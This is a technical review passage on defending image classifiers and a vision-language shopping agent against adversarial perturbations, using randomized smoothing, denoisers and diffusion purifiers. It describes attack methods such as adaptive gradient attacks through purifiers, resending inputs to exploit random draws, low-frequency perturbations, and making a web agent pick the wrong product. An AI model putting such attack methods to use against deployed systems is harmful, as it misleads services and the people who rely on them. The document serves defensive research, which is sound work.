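The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.25 and 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat", then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is about 0.32.

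The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud, and the worst case is a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog" perpendicular to the shift. If 90% of the cloud starts on the "cat" side, a shift of size s leaves a share Φ(1.28 − s/σ) there. With σ = 0.25, a shift of 0.2 leaves about 68%, and a shift of 0.32 leaves half, so "cat" loses its majority. The radius cannot be larger without further knowledge of the model, because a model with exactly this boundary would fail just beyond it.

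Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from samples. When predicting, g returns the leading label only if it is clearly ahead of the second, and otherwise abstains. To issue a certificate, Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to pick a label, then 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower bound on its probability. They allow a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong.

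Researchers report *certified accuracy* at a radius r, meaning the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. A defender without labelled images can still calculate each radius, but an answer with a large radius is stable and may still be wrong.

### Why the certificate does not cover an 8/255 attack

The attacks on DBMA could change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255. If every number changes by that much, the ℓ2 size of the change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than five times the example's certified radius of 0.32. That radius is only guaranteed to cover an ℓ∞ budget of about 1.5/255, though it also covers larger changes to fewer numbers, such as a change of 8/255 to each of 100 numbers.

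With σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 1.74 would require showing that the model changes its answer on fewer than two in a trillion noisy copies, which would take an unrealistic number of samples. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but also obscures the image. On ImageNet, increasing σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowered clean accuracy from 67% to 44%, even though Cohen and colleagues had trained the model on noisy images.

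Higher resolution does not solve the problem. Large images can tolerate more noise per pixel because the noise partly averages out between neighbouring pixels, but the ℓ2 size of an ℓ∞ attack also grows with resolution. For a 224-by-224 colour image, an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 can reach an ℓ2 size of 12.2.

The certificate does not cover attacks beyond the radius, which may succeed or fail. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius is therefore not comparable with DBMA's robust accuracy.

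### Putting a denoiser in front of an unchanged model

Ordinary classifiers handle noisy images badly, so smoothing alone gives them very small radii or wrong labels. Cohen and colleagues train the classifier on noisy images to fix this, but an API customer cannot. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead places a denoiser D before the unchanged classifier f, so that each noisy copy produces a vote f(D(x + δ)). The guarantee still holds because the proof applies to any model, including a denoiser and classifier combined.

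The denoiser only has to remove the defender's own Gaussian noise, which is much easier than removing a perturbation an attacker has chosen. It is trained first to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones, and then to produce denoised images that a classifier gives the same labels as the originals.

That second step needs gradients, which Salman and colleagues obtained either from the target model itself or from surrogates. Their certified accuracies were as follows:

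| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing without a denoiser | 7% | 4% |
| Denoiser trained with surrogates | 45% | 31% |
| Denoiser trained with the target model's gradients | 56% | 33% |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 59% | 52% |

The surrogates were other classifiers for the same dataset, which a defender without data would have to build. On CIFAR-10, one surrogate was enough if the denoiser had already learned to reconstruct images, but training only on the surrogates' labels required 14. The extra training on labels improved certification, although it left strange artefacts in the denoised images.

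Salman and colleagues also tested denoised smoothing on image-labelling services from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. They made 100 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet photographs, with σ = 0.25, and counted the label with the highest confidence as the service's answer. On all four services, smoothing certified more images with a denoiser than without one, and the denoisers trained with surrogates generally did best.

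This test is small, but it closely matches an API customer's situation because the denoisers were trained on ImageNet, without access to the services' models or training data. However, the test photographs also came from ImageNet, so they were similar to the images used to train the denoisers.

### Estimating gradients from queries

ZO-AE-DS trains the denoiser without a surrogate. Its loss is

L = ‖D(x + δ) − x‖² + γ · CE(f(D(x + δ)), f(x)),

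where CE is the cross-entropy between the target model's answers to the denoised and the original image, and γ sets its weight. The defender can calculate the gradient of the first term exactly. For the second, they need to know how the loss ℓ changes with each of the d numbers in the image z that the target model receives.

Zhang and colleagues use two estimators. The random estimator is the one behind score-based query attacks, with q random directions uᵢ, each of length 1:

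ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ (d/μ) · (ℓ(z + μuᵢ) − ℓ(z)) · uᵢ.

The coordinate estimator changes one number at a time, where eᵢ is the direction that changes only the i-th number:

ĝ = Σᵢ ((ℓ(z + μeᵢ) − ℓ(z))/μ) · eᵢ.

Both take small steps, with μ = 0.005, so they need scores from the API, and rounded scores could hide many of the differences.

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. The coordinate estimator is accurate but takes 3,073 queries per image at every training step. The random estimator can use fewer, but its error grows with d/q. With q = 192 directions, the error's average squared length is about 16 times that of the true gradient, so each training step is mostly error.

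ZO-AE-DS reduces d with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers and a decoder turns the list back into an image. Training has three parts:

1. Train the autoencoder to reproduce images. For CIFAR-10, it compresses each one to 192 numbers.
2. Place it between the denoiser and the target model, and freeze the decoder. The decoder and the target model now act as a single black box with 192 inputs.
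3. Estimate the gradient for those 192 numbers through queries, then use the chain rule to calculate exact gradients for the encoder and denoiser.

The coordinate estimator now takes 193 queries instead of 3,073. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet as the target model. Accuracy at radius 0 is the smoothed model's clean accuracy, and a radius of 0.25 is about 64/255.

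| Training method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradients, no autoencoder | 71.80% | 51.74% | 30.22% | 11.87% |
| 192 random directions, no autoencoder | 44.81% | 19.16% | 5.06% | 0.30% |
| 192 random directions, autoencoder | 63.13% | 45.69% | 27.84% | 10.89% |
| 192 coordinates, autoencoder (ZO-AE-DS) | 72.23% | 54.87% | 35.50% | 16.37% |
| True gradients, autoencoder | 75.97% | 59.12% | 38.50% | 18.18% |

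Query-based training hardly works without the autoencoder, which raises certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 19.16% to 54.87%. This is slightly above the result for true gradients without an autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder smooths the image, which would explain why it also helps when true gradients are available.

The paper gives the noise variance σ² as 0.25, which would make σ 0.5. But its results for ordinary smoothing closely match those published elsewhere for σ = 0.25, so anyone reproducing the method should check this setting first.

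Compression is more harmful for larger images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the autoencoder reduced each 224-by-224 image to 1,152 numbers, about 130 times fewer. ZO-AE-DS reached 63.60% clean accuracy and 43.13% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Training with true gradients and no autoencoder gave 89.33% and 68.87%.

### The cost of training without a surrogate

Zhang and colleagues avoid surrogates partly because copying a model can take a very large number of queries, but their own method takes far more. The published settings call for 600 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. At 193 queries per image per pass, training would take about 5.8 billion queries, which would cost $5.8 million at $1 per 1,000 and last 18 years at ten queries a second. DFMS-HL built a surrogate for the same dataset with 8.1 million queries, about 700 times fewer.

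Zhang and colleagues could run the target model on their own hardware, where each pass took about 29 minutes and all 600 would take 12 days. Of the two options, only a surrogate is realistic for a customer who pays per query.

Settings that require fewer queries do not close the gap. With only 20 random directions and the autoencoder, training would still take 630 million queries, and certified accuracy at radius 0.25 falls to 29.57%. Compressing images to 96 numbers instead of 192 would halve the number of queries the coordinate estimator needs. In a test with true gradients, this extra compression lowered certified accuracy by only about one percentage point.

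### A better denoiser for query-based training

*Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2023) replaces the denoiser in ZO-AE-DS with a U-Net, the type of network that DBMA uses for repair. It also adds two terms to the loss. One compares the target model's outputs for each clean image and its denoised version, and the other compares the two sets of images as a whole.

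On CIFAR-10 with 192 queries per gradient estimate, they obtained these certified accuracies:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-AE-DS, as they reproduced it | 70.90% | 53.45% | 33.21% | 12.45% |
| U-Net, no autoencoder | 77.89% | 58.92% | 38.31% | 21.93% |
| U-Net with autoencoder | 79.87% | 61.32% | 42.90% | 23.21% |

The paper's headline gains of 35% and 9% are percentage-point gains in clean accuracy. The 35-point gain is the U-Net's improvement over query-based training that uses neither a U-Net nor an autoencoder. At radius 0.25, the best version beats ZO-AE-DS by about eight points.

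Much of that gain seems to come from the loss. With cross-entropy alone, the U-Net and autoencoder reached 54.90% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, barely higher than ZO-AE-DS. The benefit is greater on STL-10, whose images are 96 pixels wide, with certified accuracy at the same radius rising from 33.41% to 57.93%.

At radius 0.75 on CIFAR-10, the best version reached 30.23% with 20 queries per estimate but only 23.21% with 192. This is hard to explain, because more queries should give more accurate gradients. Results may therefore vary widely between training runs, and the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

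### Replacing the original training images

Like ZO-AE-DS, the U-Net version trains on the target model's own dataset without the labels. Verma and colleagues do not test proxy images either.

Poor substitute training images are especially risky with the autoencoder. It compresses every image, including harmless ones, to 192 numbers, and the target model receives only what the decoder can reconstruct from them. An autoencoder trained on everyday photographs may blur the features that a tissue-slide classifier relies on. Training it on synthetic images from Black-Box Ripper carries the same risk.

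A sensible order is to start with a denoiser that needs no training at all, and to train one only if that fails.

### Diffusion models as ready-made denoisers

Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise, which is exactly what denoised smoothing requires. During training, they see images of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where α_t falls as the timestep t, and therefore the amount of noise, increases. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, match this to smoothing by finding the timestep at which σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t. They multiply the noisy image by √α_t, run the model once, and send its estimate of the clean image to the classifier.

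Implementers must convert σ to the diffusion model's pixel scale before choosing a timestep. Diffusion models usually represent pixels from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale becomes 0.5, and the correct timestep is where α_t = 0.8.

Generating a picture with a diffusion model normally takes many small denoising steps. For removing noise from an existing picture, a single step worked better than the usual random procedure, which tends to add details that were not in the original. A more advanced procedure without added randomness worked even better. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised a classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64% to 73%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

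With single-step denoising and a strong ImageNet classifier, certified accuracy was 71.1% at radius 0.5 and clean accuracy was 82.8%. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier trained only on that dataset reached 70.6% at radius 0.25 and 55.7% at radius 0.5. Those figures are well above ZO-AE-DS's, although the target models differ. Training the denoiser also required no queries. But the diffusion models were trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so this is not a data-free result.

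Even a good denoiser removes useful detail when there is a lot of noise. *Beyond Classification* (2025) measured the effect of diffusion denoising on clean images in several tasks. At a high noise level, classification accuracy fell from 94.89% to 80.60%, and the score for segmentation, which labels every pixel, fell from 79.26 to 61.30. At a low noise level, both scores stayed within a point of the original. However, low noise gives only a small certified radius, so a defender can't combine a large radius with the accuracy seen at low noise.

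### A text-to-image model instead of the training data

*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) uses a general image generator as the denoiser. Some generators produce a small picture, then enlarge it with a second diffusion model. The second model suits denoising because it has learned to preserve an existing picture instead of inventing a new one. Stable Diffusion is unsuitable because it works on a compressed version of the image, while the noise is in the pixels.

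The enlarging model takes as input a noisy large image and a smaller version of it. The defender has only the noisy image, so the method supplies it twice, with an empty text prompt. The method also overstates the second input's timestep by a factor of 1.8, which makes the model rely less on that input's fine detail. With CLIP as the classifier, this adjustment raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 25.2% to 29.6%. Choi and colleagues chose the factor using a small set of ImageNet images, a minor exception to their data-free setting.

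They then adapt the system to the task. The generator makes a few reference images from the class names, and they train the enlarging model on these images with a loss that includes the classifier's errors. Finally, they train the classifier on denoised versions of the same images. An API customer cannot train the classifier, and would need a surrogate to include the classifier's errors in the enlarging model's loss.

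The unadapted version needs neither weights nor queries for training. With ResNet-50 as the target model, certified accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Denoiser | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Possible through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 49.2% | 33.2% | Yes, if such a model exists |
| Text-to-image model, unadapted | 47.0% | 27.4% | Yes |
| Text-to-image model and classifier, adapted | 50.4% | 34.0% | No |

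At radius 0.5, replacing a denoiser trained on the target model's dataset with a general one lowers certified accuracy by only about two points. This is encouraging for services that label everyday photographs.

Certified accuracy is much lower on specialised images. With CLIP as the classifier, Choi and colleagues report that certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4.3% on crop diseases, 11.0% on satellite images and 5.8% on skin lesions, even after adaptation. The denoiser is not the only cause, because CLIP's clean accuracy on these tasks was only 21% to 43%. A hospital's specialised classifier would have a higher clean accuracy, but it would still need a denoiser that preserves the details of its scans.

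### API calls per prediction and per certificate

Once the denoiser is ready, every noisy copy still requires its own call to the target model. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues measured how often the smoothed model abstained with different numbers of copies. The table lists those rates along with the cost at $1 per 1,000 calls, the time at ten calls a second, and the largest radius a certificate could reach if every copy got the same label.

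| Noisy copies | Abstentions | Cost | Time | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | $0.10 | 10 seconds | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 4% | $1 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1% | $10 | 17 minutes | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | Not reported | $100 | 2.8 hours | 0.95 |

Choosing the label takes another 100 calls, so the standard procedure needs 100,100 calls to certify one image. Certifying a test set of 500 images would cost about $50,000.

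Fewer copies give weaker certificates. If 90 out of 100 copies get the label "cat", the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.775, which gives a radius of 0.19. If 90,000 out of 100,000 do, the radius is almost the full 0.32.

The guarantee is a property of the smoothed model, so a service does not have to certify every image it receives. The defender can certify a small sample in advance and use 100 noisy copies per image for everyday predictions. Certifying incoming images could still be worthwhile for a few high-stakes decisions. If an image's certified radius is larger than the assumed ℓ2 budget, the original image must have the same smoothed label, so no attack within that budget can have changed the answer.

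The denoiser also adds computing time. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying one ImageNet image takes 1.5 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, a prediction from 100 copies would take two and a half minutes on one card. CIFAR-10 images are much quicker to process, at 825 per second.

An attacker can make the service abstain often by using a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius, which cannot change the smoothed label but can bring the vote close to a tie. An attacker can also run up the defender's bill, because each outside query triggers at least 100 calls to the target model. Sending 1,000 queries costs the defender $100, whether or not the attack succeeds.

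## Using a pretrained diffusion model to clean inputs

A defender who can do without a guarantee can avoid smoothing's many API calls by using the same kind of diffusion model as a purifier, which cleans an image once and passes it on in a single query. DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this kind, works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a noise level t between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise). DiffPure uses 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet.
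2. Add Gaussian noise n to the image x, as in the diffusion model's training: x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · n.
3. Run the model to get a prediction n̂ of the noise, and subtract it to estimate the clean image: x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · n̂)/√α_t.
4. Add back a little less noise, for a slightly lower level s: x_s = √α_s · x̂ + √(1 − α_s) · (√(1 − k) · n̂ + √k · z), where z is new random noise.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no noise is left, then send the image to the target model.

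The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the noise in step 4 is new. DDIM, a common version of the procedure, sets k to 0 and so adds no randomness after step 2. DDPM, the original version, adds some new noise at every step.

Purification suits an API because it doesn't require the target model's weights, a surrogate model or any training, and it works even if the API returns only labels. It needs a diffusion model that covers the target model's subject matter. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests below, the diffusion model and the target model had the same training set, so they do not show how well purification works with a diffusion model trained on other data.

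### Why more noise removes more of everything

Suppose an attacked image differs from the original by δ. After step 2, the possible noisy versions of the two images form two clouds. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations of the noise, is

‖δ‖₂ · √(α_t / (1 − α_t)).

This distance shrinks as t rises, because α_t falls. With the usual noise schedule, an attack that changes every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 leaves the clouds about ten standard deviations apart at t = 0.1 and five at t = 0.2.

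The noise alone is therefore too weak to hide the attack. In the simple cat classifier from earlier, noise at t = 0.1 would typically move the score by about 0.09, while the attack lowers it by 0.96. The diffusion model has to remove the attack. It has learned what photographs look like and tends to replace faint, unusual patterns with more typical ones.

The formula also applies to real detail. If δ is the difference between an image of a cat with whiskers and the same image without them, more noise makes the two harder to tell apart, and the model may leave the whiskers out.

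*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. As t rose from 0.03 to 0.3, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy peaked near t = 0.2. *DiffAttack* (2023) also found that a moderate noise level worked best, partly because attackers can calculate gradients more easily when the purifier adds little noise.

### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

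DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 70.64% under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255. Attacking the whole system requires gradients through about 100 runs of a large network, and computing them directly takes more memory than a graphics card has. The evaluation therefore used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the purification, but numerical errors can make the resulting gradient inaccurate.

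Lee and Kim instead calculated gradients through a purification process with fewer steps. They also replaced AutoAttack with PGD and averaged each gradient over 20 random purifications. With this attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.84%. *ADBM* reports a similar 45.83% using exact gradients, computed by storing a few intermediate results and recomputing the rest.

DiffPure scored 81.45% under BPDA in Lee and Kim's tests. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, BPDA's shortcut works for JPEG and blurring but not for diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images. A high score under BPDA is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust.

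*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in earlier code for computing exact gradients. In one case, rounding made the time steps in the gradient calculation differ slightly from those in the purification. At DiffPure's usual noise level, the resulting error was as large as the gradient.

Kassis and colleagues also changed how they counted successful attacks. Most earlier tests purified the finished adversarial image once and checked the label. But each purification, or draw, uses new random noise, so an attacker whose image fails can send it again. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already warned in *DiffHammer* (2024) that testing one draw understates this risk. Kassis and colleagues therefore tested ten draws at every step of the attack and counted a success if any of them fooled the classifier. They also tested a defender who takes a majority vote over several draws.

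| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original report: AutoAttack, adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim: PGD, shortened purification | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*: PGD, exact gradients | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues: AutoAttack, exact gradients, one draw | 48.05% |
| The same, larger classifier and longer attack, one draw | 35.16% |
| The same, any of ten draws may fail | 17.19% |
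| The same, majority vote over ten draws | 39.45% |
| The same, majority vote over 128 draws | 47.72% |

Kassis and colleagues' most successful attack uses learned filters to alter broad areas of the image. It has no fixed per-pixel limit, but must stay below a threshold on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 draws, and on ImageNet to 0% for all three classifiers with eight draws. These results cannot be compared with those for an 8/255 budget, but they matter because diffusion models remove smooth, broad changes less well than fine patterns. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the same attack cuts accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% for both one-step denoising and a newer version of DiffPure, though *TARO*'s own purifier held up substantially better.

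All these attackers had the weights of both the classifier and the purifier. An outsider attacking an API lacks the classifier's weights, though they may be able to download the same diffusion model. Lee and Kim also tested their own purifier against Square Attack, which uses only queries. The purifier cleans each image eight times and combines ten such runs. Its accuracy was 89.38% under Square Attack, compared with 90.16% on clean images. Under PGD, its accuracy was 55.82%, but Räber and colleagues point out that Lee and Kim did not design an attack specifically for this purifier.

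A purifier can also weaken a target model that is already robust. One of Lee and Kim's adversarially trained classifiers was 69.03% accurate under attack without a purifier, 58.24% with purification at t = 0.1 and 52.97% at t = 0.2. API customers rarely know how the vendor trained the model, so they should test it with and without the purifier.

### Where the remaining robustness comes from

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals, although DiffPure's developers had suggested that it recovers them. On CIFAR-10, purification with DDPM increased the average ℓ2 distance between attacked images and their originals from 1.08 to 3.64. It also lowered SSIM, the similarity score that DAD uses, from 0.965 to 0.796.

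Liu and Wei trace the robustness to two sources, one of which is the random noise. The noise affects the purified image about 170 times as much as the choice of starting image within the attacker's limits. An attacker therefore has to average gradients over many draws of the noise, and the average often poorly predicts what will work on the next draw. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) removed this obstacle by giving the attacker the exact random numbers the purifier would use. According to Liu and Wei, robust accuracy then fell to 16.8%.

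The other source is compression. When Liu and Wei kept the random numbers fixed, purification shrank a group of similar images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. So the purifier reduces the difference between an attacked image and its original, although it moves both away from where they started. Across the diffusion models they tested, those that compressed more were also more robust under fixed randomness.

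They class the contribution from randomness as gradient masking, which makes attacks harder to find without making the system truly robust. Randomness is still useful for a service that keeps its random numbers secret and draws new ones for every request, since an outsider can't predict them. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) deliberately increased the randomness by raising k in step 4. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily with k and was highest at k = 1, where all the noise is new.

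Kassis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that an attacker with accurate gradients can make the diffusion model produce adversarial images, because it is itself a neural network that can be fooled.

### Compression models and newer purifiers

The compression models that Räber and colleagues tested involve no random noise, so noise can't explain their robustness. The team attributes it to realism, meaning how closely the decompressed images resemble natural ones. At 8/255 on ImageNet, making the model CRDR more realistic raised ResNet-50's accuracy under adaptive attack from 8.6% to 21.2%. Accuracy was 0.02% with Hyperprior, which is trained only to keep images close to the original, and 6.65% with HiFiC, a related model trained for realism. At 16/255, none of the models kept accuracy above 8%.

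These results are close to DiffPure's. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, Lee and Kim measured 38.71% for DiffPure, while Räber and colleagues measured 34.5% for CRDR. Räber and colleagues' figure for MRIC is higher but less reliable, because they tested it only against ordinary PGD. A defender who can make only one API call per image could try such a model, but a model that generates realistic texture might also add letters or small objects that were not in the original image.

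Among the purifiers of 2026, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, report some of the best results. Their method uses a model that has learned to fill in hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Adversarial perturbations upset its sense of which patches belong together, so its reconstructions get worse. AMRM-Pure runs PGD in reverse, changing the image in small steps that reduce the reconstruction error:

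x ← clip(x − λ · sign ∇L_rec(x)),

where L_rec is the reconstruction error, λ the step size, and "clip" keeps the total change within a limit.

On CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model, AMRM-Pure had a clean accuracy of 92.03% and a robust accuracy of 50.57% under PGD with averaged gradients and a budget of 8/255. DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 42.20% in the same test, with a larger classifier. Fine-tuning AMRM-Pure with the classifier's loss raised its robust accuracy to 62.13%, but an API customer would need a surrogate classifier to do this. The simpler version, without a diffusion model, had a robust accuracy of 40.53%.

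### Purifiers in front of a vision-language agent

Nearly all this evidence comes from classifiers with small, fixed-size images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on the inputs to an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. In one task, TextVQA, the agent answers questions about photographs containing text. In the other, a simulated web shop, it views a 960-by-540-pixel page with five product cards and chooses the requested product.

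Most of the results concern Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a purifier that uses attention inside the target model to pick out important regions. It adds noise at level 0.4 to those regions and 0.2 elsewhere. DC-4 is a faster version that runs the diffusion model four times instead of 200.

#### Resizing destroys text

DC normally shrinks the input to 256 by 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model was trained on. On 250 TextVQA questions, this lowered the agent's accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points (95% interval 29.5 to 42.0). Lin and colleagues then split each full-size image into overlapping tiles of that size, purified every tile and blended the edges, which reduced the loss to 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6). On 1,000 new questions, the losses were 41.5 points with resizing and 5.9 with tiling.

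The comparison slightly favors the tiled, full-size version, because it took a vote over 20 draws and the resized version over eight. Scoring four full-size draws individually and averaging the scores gave a loss of 10.8 points, which is roughly what a service using one draw should expect. The result also varies between models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model, the loss was 58.8 points with resizing and about 26.5 points with DC-4 at full size.

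#### Attacks on web-shop pages

In the web shop, the attacker altered the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. Each pixel value could change by up to 64 on a 255-point scale, so a value of 120 could become anything from 56 to 184. Such changes are visible, but two annotators still recognised the products at least as accurately as in clean photos.

The attacker had the agent's weights but did not know about the defence. Lin and colleagues made eight perturbations per page, including three designed to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, and scored each defence on the most effective one. Without a defence, 43 of 60 pages had at least one perturbation that worked.

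For a fair comparison, they set JPEG, rounding and Gaussian noise so that each reduced clean accuracy by no more than DC-4 did. They then ran an adaptive attack, which calculated gradients through each defence. For this attack, they tested a stronger setting of Gaussian noise, which cost slightly more clean accuracy than DC-4. The table shows losses on 200 clean pages and accuracy on 60 attacked ones, with 95% intervals in brackets:

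| Defence | Loss on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
| DC-4 with noise level 0.3 outside the important regions | 5.3 points | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |
| Diffusion at level 0.2 everywhere | 4.0 points | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
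| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 points | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |

The gap between DC-4 and JPEG is too large to be due to a small sample. On 273 new pages, DC-4 kept 83.2% against the unaware attacker, while the best of the matched filters kept 44.0%. Stronger JPEG compression, at quality 10, kept 68.3% on the original 60 pages but lost 7.5 points on clean ones.

The test favours the purifier in one respect, because the product photos and the diffusion model's training images both come from ImageNet. A shop selling goods that ImageNet does not cover might see a larger loss on clean pages.

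DC uses attention to find important regions, which an API customer can't see but doesn't need. Without attention, DC-4 lost no clean accuracy and kept 84.2% against the unaware attacker, well within the margin of error of the version with attention. SSNI, a purifier that estimates a noise level for each image, kept 56.7%, while a fixed level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate barely changed under broad, smooth perturbations because they looked so much like normal content.

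#### JPEG against a better-prepared attacker

Lin and colleagues also attacked 126 TextVQA images with a budget of 8/255. With JPEG at quality 20, accuracy was 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities of 60 to 95, but fell to 57.1% when the attacker added a perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10. JPEG's apparent robustness therefore came partly from using a quality the attacker had not expected. Against the same enlarged set of perturbations, accuracy was 87.6% with DC-4 and 22.8% without a defence.

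#### Why the adaptive figures are upper bounds

A successful attack proves that the system can fail on that page, but when an attack fails, another might still succeed. True robust accuracy under the same budget is therefore at most the measured figure. The gap is likely to be wider for diffusion purifiers than for JPEG because random noise makes their gradients less reliable.

The attack ran for 60 steps and averaged each gradient over only two draws. In a check on 20 pages, Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps and added a restart. This lowered accuracy from 95% to 80% with diffusion at level 0.2, and from 97.5% to 95% with DC-4. These pages were evidently easier to defend than average, so the check is little help in estimating how far the 57.5% might fall. Using eight draws per step instead of two made almost no further difference, but Kassis and colleagues found that gradients on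 CIFAR-10 keep getting more reliable up to about 64 draws.

### Noise level, steps, draws and voting

For the noise level, 0.2 is a reasonable starting point. Lee and Kim's results on CIFAR-10 peaked there, and Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern on web-shop pages when they used one level for the whole image:

| Noise level | Loss on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware |
|---|---|---|
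| 0.1 | 1.0 point | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

A defender without labelled images can estimate the loss by sending several hundred ordinary images to the API with and without purification and counting how often the answer changes. With 500 images and one draw each, this takes 1,000 queries, or about $1 at the price assumed earlier. If small text or fine detail matters, the defender should purify full-size tiles rather than resize the image. On a web-shop page, DC-4 takes 1.05 seconds per draw with tiles and 0.29 seconds with resizing.

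Reducing the number of denoising steps hurts accuracy less with DDIM than with DDPM. In *ADBM*'s tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, cutting DDIM from 100 steps to one lowered clean accuracy from 93.50% to 91.80% and left robust accuracy at about 41%. With DDPM, cutting the steps from 100 to five lowered clean accuracy from 90.49% to 68.75% and robust accuracy from 45.83% to 31.25%.

Voting over several draws is the main protection against an attacker who resends the same image. Suppose each draw has a 20% chance of giving the attacker's label. If the service uses one draw, an attacker who sends the image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If it takes a majority vote over 11 draws, each attempt has a 1.2% chance of success, and the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts falls to 11%. Voting does not help when most draws give the attacker's label, as they do under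 Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack.

A majority vote needs only the model's labels. For free-text answers, the service can return the most common answer. In the web shop, Lin and colleagues instead averaged the model's scores over four draws, which many APIs would not allow. Voting also improves accuracy on clean images. In Kassis and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 89.06% with one draw to 91.02% with ten and 92.19% with 128.

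The table gives measured times for purification on data-centre graphics cards, an A100 for DiffPure and an H100 for DC:

| Purifier and input | Draws | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 image | 1 | 5.3 seconds |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 image | 10 | 6.5 seconds |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 image | 128 | 26.5 seconds |
| DiffPure, ImageNet image | 1 | 7 seconds |
| DiffPure, ImageNet image | 8 | 25 seconds |
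| DC with 200 steps, web-shop page | 1 | 45.6 seconds |
| DC-4, web-shop page | 1 | 1.05 seconds |
| DC with 200 steps, TextVQA photograph | 1 | 63.7 seconds |
| DC-4, TextVQA photograph | 1 | 1.4 seconds |

Ten draws of a small image take little longer than one because the card processes them together. Busy services can also purify different customers' images together. Dou and colleagues report that DiffPure took 12.4 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds per image, to purify a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images on an A40, another data-centre card.

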